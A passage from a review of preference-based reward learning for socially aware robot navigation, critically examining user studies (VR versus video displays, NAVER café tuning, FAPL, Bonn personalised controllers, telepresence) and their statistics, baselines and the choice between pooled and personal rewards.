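### Three policies from three sets of answers

De Heuvel and colleagues then trained a separate reward network on the 775 answers from each display. They used each network in the weighted sum described earlier to train a policy for 500,000 time steps. They trained a fourth policy with only the task reward. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated trips per policy.

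| | VR | Video from above | First-person video | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Trips with a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |
| Area between path and straight line | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |

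The researchers conclude that the differences between displays carry over into the robots' behaviour. The VR policy kept 13 cm more distance and the overhead policy drove straighter, which matches what participants chose in those displays. But the first-person policy took the longest and most curved paths of all, even though participants chose straighter paths with first-person video than in VR.

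Chance in training could explain both that mismatch and the differences that fit. Reinforcement learning starts from random network parameters and explores at random, so two policies trained on the same reward can behave differently. Running each policy 1,000 times measures that policy precisely but can't show how another policy trained on the same answers would drive. De Heuvel's group trained ten policies per setting for EnQuery, but they report no repeated training runs in this study. They describe the differences in policy outcomes as significant but report no statistical test.

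They also conclude that preferences improved navigation around people, with VR giving the best balance of efficiency and safety. The VR policy kept 8 cm more distance than the policy trained without preferences and arrived slightly sooner, but the overhead policy kept 5 cm less. The researchers call the first-person policy the safest because of its collision rate, but as noted earlier, differences that small could be due to chance. They also describe the policies trained with preferences as smoother, but all three turned more in total than the one trained without. The sample paths they show may well look smoother, but no participant judged them.

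### A motionless person and a small robot

The simulated scene contained one person, who stood still among boxes, so participants never had to step aside, walk towards the robot or guess whether it would give way. The early sideways move that people liked in Shiba's hallway could not be tested either. The robot was a small Turtlebot. People in the augmented-reality study wanted more distance from a full-size humanoid than from scaled-down versions of it, so the clearances people chose here may be too small for a chest-high delivery robot.

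Participants in VR studies can move around. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses a dataset in which 60 people followed a robot through a virtual warehouse with other moving agents. The simulation paused at random moments so that participants could rate how competent the robot seemed and how clear its intentions were, which produced 2,964 samples. Participants rated single drives, so the data can't show whether people choosing between two trajectories would make the same choice in VR as on a screen.

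The 31 participants in the Bonn-KTH study were also young (mean age 24.6 years, standard deviation 3.7), and 21 were men. An older person who walks unsteadily may want more room and more warning, and may find a headset harder to use. For a care robot in a nursing home, researchers would have to compare the three displays again with residents before relying on answers from any of them.

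## Testing the learned behaviour on people

The choice of display matters again when people judge the finished policy, because a robot that looks considerate on video may feel intrusive in person. Researchers can also test a method without any people, by having a program with a known reward answer the questions. These tests support different conclusions:

| Test | Who judges | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
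|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | A program with a known reward | The method can find behaviour that scores well on that reward | Whether anyone wants that behaviour |
| Choice between videos | People watching a screen | Viewers prefer the learned behaviour | How it feels to stand in the robot's way |
| Encounter in virtual reality | The person the virtual robot passes | People feel comfortable near a life-size robot | Noise, sensor errors and physical risk |
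| Encounter with a real robot | The person the real robot passes | People accept the whole system, including its sensors and motors | Which part of the system they liked or disliked |

Choi and colleagues used a simulated user before they asked people to tune their café robot. This was a program that always chose the drive with the higher score. The score rewarded progress along the route, penalised close calls, or did both, depending on the version. After 100 answers, the settings found this way did about as well as nine policies with fixed settings, or better. They repeated each search three times to check that the results were consistent. This is good evidence that the search works, but the simulated user never made a mistake, and its scores used the same kinds of terms as the policy's own reward.

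Videos allow researchers to reach many people cheaply. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* includes an online test with 80 participants, who earned $3 each for about 15 minutes. They watched ten scenes from above, once with the robot's original behaviour and once with an alternative. After each video, they guessed how competent the robot had seemed to the person following it. Eighty people watching 20 videos each gives 1,600 ratings, but these all concern the same ten scenes, so recruiting more viewers would not show whether the method works in other scenes.

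Researchers could calculate measures such as the closest distance to a person instead of collecting ratings, but these measures don't always match people's opinions. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) describes aligning the two as a remaining challenge.

### NAVER: 27 out of 30

The five people whose 100 answers had tuned the NAVER robot, three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers, also tested the result. Each compared six pairs of simulated drives, with one drive in each pair using the tuned settings and the other using random settings. They chose the tuned behaviour in 27 of 30 comparisons. Choi and colleagues then filmed a real robot in a café, ten times with the tuned settings and ten times with random ones. The same five people compared six pairs of videos each and chose the tuned behaviour in 28 of 30 comparisons.

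If every answer were an independent coin toss, the chance of 27 or more choices for the tuned robot would be

(4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 27, 28, 29 and 30 such choices. For 28 or more, the chance is about 4 in ten million.

The answers were not independent, though, because each person gave six, and someone who likes slow turns will probably prefer the robot with slow turns every time. Counting each person once is more cautious. Only three of the 30 simulated choices favoured random settings, so nobody can have chosen random settings more often than the tuned ones. If all five people chose the tuned robot more often, the probability of that happening by coin tosses is 1 in 32, about 3%. Even this calculation treats the five people as independent, although they had agreed on what a good café robot should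 do before answering any questions.

The thirty real-world comparisons also reused videos of only ten drives of each kind. Each drive appeared three times on average, so one very clumsy drive with random settings could have lost several votes.

In simulation, participants had trouble judging the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, so the researchers displayed the speed, the shortest estimated time to a collision and running totals of several reward terms. Participants could have chosen by comparing these numbers instead of watching the robot. The café videos didn't show the numbers, and the tuned robot did just as well there, so the numbers can't explain the whole result.

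The same people supplied the preferences and judged the outcome, so the trial shows that the search found a setting they liked, but not whether the café's customers would like it. The judges watched the real robot on video, so the trial doesn't measure how comfortable people feel near it.

Random settings are also a weak baseline. Suppose a suitable café robot needs a top speed of at least 0.9 m/s, a top turning speed of at most 0.6 rad/s and a penalty that starts at least three seconds before a collision. Fewer than 3% of random settings drawn from Choi and colleagues' ranges would meet all three conditions. An engineer who knew what the group wanted could have chosen much better settings by hand, and comparing the tuned robot with those settings would show what the 100 answers added. The nine fixed settings from the simulated-user test would also have been harder to beat, but Choi and colleagues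 didn't show them to people.

### FAPL: walking with three controllers

Wang and colleagues had ten people walk near a real robot. They divided the participants, eight men and two women with an average age of 21.9, into two groups. The robot and the participants each moved from a starting point to a goal in an open space of about 23 by 16 m. Participants could move as they liked.

The robot ran under one of three controllers: FAPL, a simpler version of it called APL, or SARL, which had learned from the handcrafted reward. SARL had the lowest discomfort frequency of the rival methods in simulation. Each of the two groups tested all three controllers in three arrangements of starting points and goals, for a total of 18 tests. The order of the controllers was random, and participants didn't know which one was active. After each test, they rated the robot's comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

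This design avoids several problems of the NAVER trial, because the participants experienced the robot directly and SARL is a credible baseline. But the trial is small, with only six runs per controller across the 18 tests. If the groups were equal in size and everyone answered after every test, there were 30 questionnaires per controller. These ratings aren't independent, because five people who see the robot stop abruptly in the same test will probably all mark it down.

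#### Separating close encounters from the rest

For each test, Wang and colleagues classed participants who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot as close-interaction participants, and everyone else as non-close. They did this to make the comparison fair, since someone on the far side of the space can hardly judge how comfortable it is to be near the robot.

Participants close to the robot rated FAPL clearly higher than the other two controllers for comfort and naturalness. Those farther away gave all three similar, middling scores for comfort, but their naturalness ratings resembled those of the close participants. Wang and colleagues attribute this resemblance to the noise of the robot's sudden stops, which people farther away could hear.

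The two-second rule excludes many close passes. If distance is measured between the centres of the two bodies, a person walking at 1 m/s past a stationary robot spends at most 1.2 seconds within 0.6 m of it, and less if the robot is coming the other way. Slow or hesitant encounters would therefore count as close, but a quick brush past someone's elbow would not.

A further problem is that the robot's behaviour helps determine who ends up in which category. The following invented example shows why this matters:

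| | Robot A often comes close | Robot B usually keeps its distance |
|---|---|---|
| Close participants | 6 people, average comfort 2 | 1 person, average comfort 2 |
| Other participants | 4 people, average comfort 4 | 9 people, average comfort 4 |
| Everyone | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Within each category, the two robots look equally comfortable, yet people were better off with robot B because fewer of them had an unpleasant encounter. In the real trial, FAPL scored better among the close participants, so the split did not hide its advantage. But if FAPL rarely came close to anyone, its score in that category is based on few ratings. Averages over all participants and the number of close encounters per controller would make the comparison more complete. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for either category.

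The interviews help explain the ratings. One participant liked FAPL because it "turned left to give me enough space" before they came close. This resembles the early sideways move that people preferred in Shiba's hallway study. The participant who complained about SARL's sudden stops said APL sometimes stopped suddenly too. The hardware safeguard mentioned earlier may have caused some of these stops, so people might have rated the same policies differently on a robot without it.

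*NaviSTAR* (2023) describes a similar trial with eight participants, seven of them men. It compared a planner trained on 5,000 preferences with three other learned planners. The planners again ran in random order, without participants being told which was active. This time participants had the same instructions, starting points and goals for each planner, which makes the runs easier to compare but leaves less room for natural reactions. The researchers added two ratings and multiplied the sum by ten, so scores run from 20 to 100. A score of 60 is therefore neutral, although it could easily be mistaken for 60%.

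### Bonn: judging a controller trained on one's own paths

Of the three trials, the first Bonn study comes closest to testing personalisation. The 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women, came to two sessions. In the first, they drew their preferred paths in the virtual corridor and room. De Heuvel and colleagues then trained each person's policies on these drawings before the second session.

In the second session, participants watched three robots in virtual reality:

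- **Social cost model:** a conventional planner that treats space near people as costly.
- **Dynamic window approach:** a conventional planner that tries out possible speeds and turning rates and picks a good one that avoids obstacles.
- **Personalised controller:** the policy trained on the participant's own drawings.

Participants saw each robot in both environments from the four positions they had used for drawing. They then rated how comfortable its navigation was, how often it drove too close and how well it reflected their preferences.

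De Heuvel and colleagues compared the ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each participant, it takes the difference between the ratings of two robots, ranks these differences by size and checks whether they mostly favour the same robot. The result, z, is close to zero if they don't:

| Question | Personalised vs. social cost | Personalised vs. dynamic window | Social cost vs. dynamic window |
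|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −4.17 | −4.01 | −1.81 |
| Driving too close | −4.29 | −4.20 | −3.61 |
| Preferences reflected | −4.01 | −4.06 | −1.97 |

The personalised controller did significantly better than both rivals on all three questions, with p below 0.001 each time. These values are close to the most extreme possible. If all 24 participants favour the same robot and no two differences are equal in size,

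z = −(24 × 25/4) / √(24 × 25 × 49/24) = −150/35 = −4.29

so participants must have been almost unanimous. That doesn't tell us how large the differences were, because the test would give the same z if everyone rated their own controller only slightly higher.

De Heuvel and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two conventional planners. However, their z of −3.61 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003, so either the z-value is a misprint or the planners did differ in how often they came too close.

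#### Why the robot may have scored so well

Participants always saw the social cost model first, the dynamic window approach second and their own controller last. By then, they were more used to the virtual robot, and the two earlier robots may have made the third look better. De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have affected the results. Three robots can appear in six orders, so the researchers could have given each order to four of the 24 participants. (A shorter report by de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, in *Teaching Personalized Robot Navigation through Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, says that the robots appeared in "unknown order", which may only mean that participants did not know it.)

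Participants were not told which controller they were watching, but some could probably guess. Someone who had drawn a path along the wall and then saw only one of three robots follow the wall would easily recognise it as theirs, and might rate it higher for that reason.

The personalised robots also took longer paths and kept more distance than the conventional ones. People may have liked the extra room and cared little about the finer details of their drawings. A comparison with a conventional planner that kept 1.1 m from people, the average distance in the drawings, would have tested this.

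#### The real robot and the survey

Participants then saw their own controller running on a real robot in the room. On a five-point scale, they rated their comfort 4.5, how well the controller reflected their preferences 4.3, and how natural the transition from virtual reality felt 4.5. The conventional planners did not run on the real robot, so there are no equivalent ratings to compare these with.

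De Heuvel and colleagues list each of these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, but whole-number ratings with an average of 4.5 have a standard deviation of at least 0.5. The 0.1 is probably the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With 24 participants and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.5/√24, or about 0.1.

The survey also asked participants how important it was for the robot to learn their navigation preferences, and whether they cared more about personalisation or the shortest path. They strongly favoured personalisation, but they had just spent about 20 minutes drawing paths for a robot. The question also didn't say how much longer the personalised path would be, so someone who would accept only a five-second detour might give the same answer as someone who would accept a one-minute detour.

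*Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality*, the group's follow-up study, let the user walk while the robot drove. It included no new test with participants and refers instead to the ratings from this first study, where the person stood still.

### What a stronger test needs

Comparisons like those in the FAPL and Bonn trials are rare. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Only 16 surveyed people who had encountered the robot, and only six of these also had them judge another group's algorithm. The other ten collected opinions only on their own method, so their surveys can't show that it is better than any other.

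#### Strong rivals

Twenty-six of the reviewed papers claimed to outperform rival algorithms, but 22 of them based the claim on at most two measures or at most two rivals. More than a third of the papers that used outside rivals gave no reason for choosing them. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues warn that researchers can choose benchmarks that favour the conclusions they want to present.

Francis and colleagues recommend including a very simple planner as a lower baseline, such as one that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles. A human driver or the best available algorithm can serve as an upper baseline. The random settings in NAVER's trial were a useful lower baseline, but the trial had no upper one.

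*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which eight controllers were each run five times in each of eight situations, such as passing and crossing, for a total of 320 runs with a real robot. Thirty people took part and rated the controllers without knowing which was which. Cameras tracked everyone's position to within millimetres. The dynamic window approach, with an added cost for the space around people, especially in front of them, was one of the two controllers that stood out. The Bonn trial tested this planner without the added cost, so its participants saw a weaker version.

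None of the eight controllers was a learned policy. Trepella and colleagues had planned to include some, but most of the policies trained with social rewards failed too often outside simulation. One popular model could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the eight controllers they tested made 20 per second. A policy that people like in virtual reality may therefore work too poorly on a real robot to be compared fairly with other controllers.

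The test space measured only 4 by 5 m, so the robot and a person could never be more than about 6.4 m apart. This was too small to test the early move that people liked in Shiba's hallway, which began at eight metres. Participants also wore a 33 by 30 cm tracking frame around their necks, which may have changed how they moved.

#### New participants and new situations

A policy meant for a whole group should be tested on people who did not help train it. Francis and colleagues describe several cases in which robots that had worked well around their developers collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. Researchers at the symposium that led to the guidelines also reported that people unfamiliar with robots forgave fewer mistakes than robotics researchers did. The tuned NAVER robot was never tested with such people, and the participants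 in the FAPL trial were nearly all young adults. Wang and colleagues don't say whether any of these participants had also supplied preferences.

A user-specific policy has to be tested with the user it was made for, so researchers need new situations, rather than new users, to check whether it generalises. The Bonn participants rated their controllers in the same four positions for which they had drawn paths, so a policy that had merely memorised the drawings could have scored well. De Heuvel and colleagues also tested other positions, but they only plotted the robot's paths and did not ask the participants to rate them.

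#### Another user's policy as a control

The Bonn trial compared each personalised controller with planners that had not learned from people, so its success does not show whether people want a robot trained on their own paths or just one trained on any person's paths. To test this, researchers could show each participant their own policy and another participant's, unlabelled and in random order, with both policies otherwise trained in the same way.

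This control would have required no extra training, because de Heuvel and colleagues already had a policy for every participant in both environments. If participants had no preference for their own policy, each would have a 50% chance of choosing it. With 24 participants, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would then occur 2.3% of the time. For a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7, the figure would be 6.4%, above the usual 5% threshold.

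Some participants probably drew similar paths, so swapping their policies would make little difference. Researchers could instead give each person a policy with a clearly different style, to see whether personalisation matters to people with unusual wishes. But this makes the test easier to pass, and it doesn't show how much personalisation would help a typical user, which random swaps do.

#### Enough people and reliable questions

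Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 runs for trials with real robots, or a number calculated from the variation in the data. For example, suppose each person rates two robots, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point. They need about 8 × (1/0.5)² = 32 people. To detect a quarter of a point, they need four times as many.

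The survey questions need testing too. Francis and colleagues recommend surveys that earlier studies have checked, for example by giving them to the same people twice. They also advise asking several questions on the same topic and calculating Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer them. Alpha can't be calculated for the FAPL questionnaire, which used single ratings for comfort and naturalness, or for the Bonn trial, which had one question per topic. But more questions would make each session longer, and people answer long surveys less reliably.

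#### Repeated encounters

People change how they behave around a robot as they get to know it. According to Francis and colleagues, a first encounter can quickly improve measures such as time and efficiency because the person has learned what to expect. Someone may react differently to a robot on the hundredth encounter than on the tenth. In a long-running trial with a socially assistive robot, the robot's faults did not affect participants' overall acceptance of it.

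None of the three trials followed people for weeks. The Bonn participants came twice, but rated the finished controller only in the second session. A home robot would pass the same person many times a day, so people could grow annoyed by a wide detour that seemed considerate at first, or stop minding a close pass that used to alarm them. Repeating the same comparison after several weeks of use would show whether their preferences change. It should again include another user's policy, since people may come to prefer a robot's behaviour just because they are used to it.

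## Whether the reward represents one person, a group or a norm

Giving each participant another user's policy would show whether personalisation matters, but many studies of learned rewards never produce a policy for an individual user. The phrase "aligned with human preferences" covers three different targets:

| Target | Data needed | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| One person's preference | Answers from that person | The person prefers this policy to one trained for somebody else |
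| A group's average preference | Answers from a sample of the group | Other members of the group prefer it to a strong rival |
| A social norm | Evidence of what people in a setting expect | People there recognise the behaviour as right and object when the robot departs from it |

In the study of three displays, de Heuvel and colleagues call their policies "preference-aligned". Wang and colleagues write that FAPL can tailor a robot's behaviour to human expectations and comfort. Both teams merged many raters' answers into one reward, so at best they estimated a group average. Neither team fitted the reward to a single user or asked what people in a particular place expect.

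### What pooling does to disagreement

In the earlier example of six users who want a wide detour and four who want a close pass, a policy trained on everyone's answers always takes the detour. This happens even though the reward network represents the split correctly, with a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A larger sample with the same split wouldn't help the minority.

Pooling also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose instead that 60% slightly prefer a quick, close pass, rating its comfort 6 out of 7 and that of a wide pass 5. The other 40% find the close pass frightening and rate it 2, but rate the wide one 6. Average comfort is 4.4 for the close pass and 5.4 for the wide one. If each person makes one choice, the close pass still wins the vote, so the policy adopts the behaviour with the lower average comfort.

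For an arbitrary norm, such as which side to pass on, following the majority can be the right solution because the minority gives up only a slight preference and can predict what the robot will do. Passing distance is different, since a predictable robot can still come too close for someone's comfort.

Researchers can check how much their raters disagree if they record who gave each answer. In the study of displays, pairs of trajectories were drawn at random, so at least two people should have judged about 230 of the 500 pairs. The data could therefore show how often two people choose the same trajectory, but de Heuvel and colleagues report only how often each person's own answers matched between displays. They could also have tried learning a separate reward for each participant, since EnQuery had already learned a simulated user's preference from 15 answers.

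*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* argues that a single reward for everyone is a poor choice where people are likely to disagree. Its main example is language models. The paper derives a bound on the error of a reward model that can adapt to a user. The bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of answers, so a thousand answers from ten people are not equivalent to a thousand from 200.

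### How much people's trade-offs differ

Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, studied how people weigh time against risk. They asked 82 people from a university, aged 21 to 32, to imagine shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants had to get from the shop's entrance to the milk, and faster shopping would bring better ratings and tips. In each of nine trials, they picked their most and least preferred of three paths:

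| Path | Time | Sick people on the way | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 0–1 | 0 |
| C | 10 minutes | 1–2 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 minutes | 2–3 | 1 |

The trials varied how ill these people were and how likely they were to cough at the shopper. The preferred paths scored 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between participants. Individual averages ranged from 0 to 1, so at least one person always took the safest path and at least one always took the fastest.

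Chance alone is unlikely to explain this spread. If everyone had the same tendencies and made each choice independently, the standard deviation of an average over nine trials would be at most √(0.6 × 0.4/9), or about 0.16.

Participants also reported how much each factor had influenced them. Time received 41% of the weight on average and risk 59%, but both ranged from 0 to 100%. (The researchers averaged three risk factors instead of adding them up, so someone who gave time and each risk factor a quarter of the weight counts as 50% time.)

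Participants' scores on both standard questionnaires were unrelated to the paths they chose. One had eight questions about willingness to take risks, such as whether they enjoy taking risks in most aspects of life, and the other had six about how hurried they are. A robot would therefore have had trouble inferring these people's trade-offs from a short personality test, and Suresh and colleagues suggest learning them during use instead.

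They also conclude that cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight rare outcomes and feel losses more strongly than gains, describes the choices best. Its average deviation from participants' choices was 0.2, compared with 0.3 for a model that concentrates on the worst outcomes and 0.4 for expected risk. But the comparison favoured prospect theory, which could never do worse than the others. For each participant, the researchers used its best match among three patterns of behaviour, while the second model had only two of these patterns and expected risk had one.

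The study shows that people make different trade-offs in a crowded place, but the participants were choosing their own path through an imagined shop. Someone who accepts a risk of infection to save ten minutes may still want a robot to keep its distance.

### Different complaints, similar remedies

Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024), in *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, collected complaints about a robot that people met in person. Twelve participants with design experience walked through an indoor crossing six times while an operator steered a small wheeled robot around them. The robot's behaviours included blocking their way, following them, speeding up and stopping suddenly. Participants pressed a button whenever they found its behaviour inappropriate, then watched the recordings and explained each press.

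Participants reported 139 incidents, between 2 and 18 per person. Blocking accounted for 59 and acceleration for 48. One participant complained only about acceleration, while for two others more than 65% of complaints were about blocking and less than 15% about acceleration. A reward that penalises only blocking would satisfy some of these people but address none of the first participant's complaints. Only five complaints were about the robot coming too close, although most handcrafted social rewards concentrate on distance. The paths were just 0.8 to 1.2 m wide, which may have made people more tolerant of a close pass.

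A week later, the same people rated 12 possible corrections for each of their own incidents. Moving to the side and then stopping had the highest average rating, 1.19 on a scale that appears to run from −2 to 2. Carrying on as before averaged −1.43. So people with different complaints can accept the same remedy, which makes moving aside and stopping a reasonable default for narrow spaces.

However, Zhou and colleagues averaged over incidents, so a person with 18 complaints counted nine times as much as a person with two. The two participants who complained most contributed 36 of the 139 incidents. The statistical tests also treat ratings from the same 12 people as independent. Averaging each person's ratings first would show whether the default suits most participants or mainly those who complain often. Participants also only imagined the corrections and never saw the robot move aside.

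### Does a personal model predict better?

If disagreement reflects stable tastes, a model that knows who is judging should predict ratings better than one that doesn't. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, tested this with a method from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film from their other ratings and those of other viewers. Here, scenes take the place of films. The predicted rating of a robot action is

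(p ⊙ (q + h) + h) · r + b₁ + b₂ + b₃

where p is a list of numbers that describes the person, q describes the scene as learned from its ratings, h describes the scene as calculated from its layout and contents, and r describes the action. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot multiplies them in the same way and adds up the results. The three b terms allow for generous raters, popular scenes and the overall average.

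The researchers added this method to several neural networks that predict ratings from the scene alone. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for the best network on each dataset.

| | SocNav1 (navigation) | MannersDB+ (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave ratings | 12 | 444 |
| Scenes rated per person | 773 | 21 |
| Correlation, scene only | 0.92 | 0.31 |
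| Correlation, with StARS | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Personalisation seems to matter much more for questions such as whether a robot should vacuum or start a conversation than for where it should be among people. But the navigation scores also varied almost twice as much as the scores for those other questions. If the scenes range from an empty room to a robot about to hit someone, a shared model can get a high correlation from the obvious cases and still miss disagreements about acceptable ways to pass. The 12 raters may also have had more similar tastes than the public.

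StARS's gains over the basic network reflect more than individual taste. StARS also learns from other people's ratings of the same scene, which the basic network can't do as directly. The term for generous raters raises all of a person's scores equally, so it improves predictions without changing which action the robot should choose. Testing a version with the scene and generosity terms but without p would separate their effects from that of p. The test used new ratings from people whose earlier ratings were in the training data, so it doesn't show how well StARS would work for a new user.

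### Age, disability and culture

Singamaneni and colleagues suggest that robots could recognise characteristics such as age, gender and height and adjust their behaviour accordingly. This would help if such groups have clearly different needs, but each group would still be represented by an average. A robot that keeps extra distance from everyone over 70 would not suit a 75-year-old who finds the detours patronising.

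The user studies provide little evidence about older people. Participants averaged 25.6 years old in the shopping study and 28.8 in the study of complaints, and were younger still in FAPL's trial and the study of displays. None of these studies compares age groups or people with and without disabilities, so even with more students they couldn't show, for example, whether a blind person would want a robot to announce itself.

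Experience with robots may also matter. *CHARM* (2025) collected feedback on two robot tasks from 46 people in a public space. The feedback was related to people's personal characteristics, especially experience with robots and education, and was easier to predict when these characteristics were included. FAPL's ten raters all studied or worked in robotics, so their answers may differ from those of the people its robot would meet.

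Some evidence suggests that preferences for robot behaviour vary by culture. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) describes an experiment in which German participants placed a robot farther away than Arab participants did, at about 65 cm. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) cites several studies in which people tended to prefer robots that followed their own culture's norms. These findings are a reason to collect new data before moving a robot to another country, but they don't justify guessing a person's preferred distance from their apparent nationality, since people within a country also differ.

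### The operator and the people around the robot

A telepresence robot lets its user, a remote operator, move through a building and talk to people there. These bystanders may not want a visit. Bacchin, Beraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based People-Aware Navigation for Telepresence Robots*, built a system that takes both the user and bystanders into account. The software estimates from behaviour whether someone wants to interact, which is mainly what "preference" means here, but it doesn't learn a reward.

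The operator watches the robot's camera image and presses left or right. Software then draws several maps of the floor around the robot, each of which gives every spot a probability. The maps cover, among other things:

- obstacles
- where people will probably be in one second
- the operator's latest commands
- which bystanders want to interact, judged by whether they keep looking at the robot
- whom the operator wants to approach, judged by how close the person is and how steadily the robot faces them

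The software multiplies the maps together and sends the robot towards the spot with the highest result, updating this choice five times a second. Multiplication causes a problem when the operator and a bystander want different things, because a zero on either map rules out a spot completely. Bacchin and colleagues therefore rescale the two maps about interaction to run from 0.5 to 1. An invented example with two of the maps shows the effect:

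| | In front of a person looking at the robot | Farther down the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Bystander's interest, rescaled | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The robot drives on, as the operator wants. Without rescaling, the corridor would score zero and the robot would stop for the bystander. If the operator stops sending commands, their influence fades and the bystander's interest can determine what the robot does. Rescaling sets a lower limit on the score for that interest, so a bystander's wish to talk can at most double one spot's score relative to another's. The map of people's future positions has no such limit, so it can nearly rule out a spot where someone is about to walk. The design therefore gives bystanders strong protection from collisions but only moderate influence over whether a conversation happens.

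#### What the tests found

Forty-five people took part in tests with a real robot, as operators or as people near it. In each test, the operator drove the robot past someone walking in a corridor, stopped for a person who was looking at it, and later approached two people who were talking. The researchers compared their system with a version that used standard software for keeping away from people, and with direct control.

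| | Full system | Standard social software | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation targets reached | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Intended interactions achieved | 63% | 26% | 100% |
| Time the operator spent giving commands | 27% | 28% | 100% |
| People standing nearby who found the distance adequate | 50% | 22% | 42% |

Direct control was the most reliable way for operators to get where they wanted, but it took all their attention, and two thirds of them preferred the full system. People walking in the corridor reported feeling more comfortable and less afraid of a collision with the full system than with the other two, although the researchers give no significance tests for the questionnaires. Both assisted versions also kept the robot's path farther from the walker's than direct control did. The researchers measured this with the Fréchet distance, which reflects the largest gap between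 two paths, not how close the robot came as it passed.

The two people in conversation didn't look at the robot, yet the test counted as a success if the robot stopped within two metres of them for ten seconds. The operator's wish outweighed the bystanders' apparent lack of interest. The system has no signal for "please leave us alone" that would reliably stop an operator who keeps steering towards someone. Gaze is also ambiguous, since people may watch the robot because they are curious or worried. The researchers told people whether to look at the robot, so the results don't show whether gaze reveals what bystanders want.

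### Which reward suits which place

A pooled reward makes sense in public spaces, where a robot meets strangers for a few seconds and can't know their preferences. Asking would burden them. In the shopping study, 14 of 82 participants saw no point in explaining their intentions to a robot, and some wanted the robot to infer these intentions from their behaviour.

But a pooled reward can be designed to suit nearly everyone instead of following the majority or the average. Suppose ten people need gaps of at least 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 50, 60, 60, 80 and 120 cm to feel comfortable. The average is 58 cm, which is too close for four of them. A gap of 80 cm suits nine but makes detours slightly longer. Where there is room, designers could choose the larger gap, but only if they keep the individual answers.

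In homes and care settings, the robot meets the same people every day, so it is worth learning their individual preferences. A robot shouldn't treat a resident who startles easily according to the average preferences of 30 students. But a personal reward needs updating. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) points out that preferences depend on context and on the norms of a person's group, and argues that a robot that adapts to someone also changes what that person prefers. For example, a user who always gets a wide detour may come to find an ordinary pass alarming. If the robot then widens its detours further, it will seem to be following a preference that it helped create. A home also has visitors and carers, whom the resident's reward doesn't represent.

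A third design sets shared limits and lets each user adjust the robot's behaviour within them. Some systems described earlier work partly like this. The NAVER robot stops when a collision is less than a second away, whatever its settings, and the Bonn policy keeps a fixed weight on avoiding collisions. Designers could protect bystanders in the same way, by letting a user increase the robot's distance from other people but not reduce it below a shared minimum.

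The minimum distance has to depend on the place. In the narrowest hallway of the Woven City study, the delivery robot and a broad resident have at most 25 cm between them, so a fixed limit of 50 cm would make passing impossible. The rule could instead require the robot to move aside and stop until the person has passed, as participants in the Delft study of complaints preferred. Such limits also affect people who never chose the robot, so researchers can't set them from its users' answers alone. In a nursing home, they would also have to ask the residents, visitors and staff who only meet the robot in the corridor.
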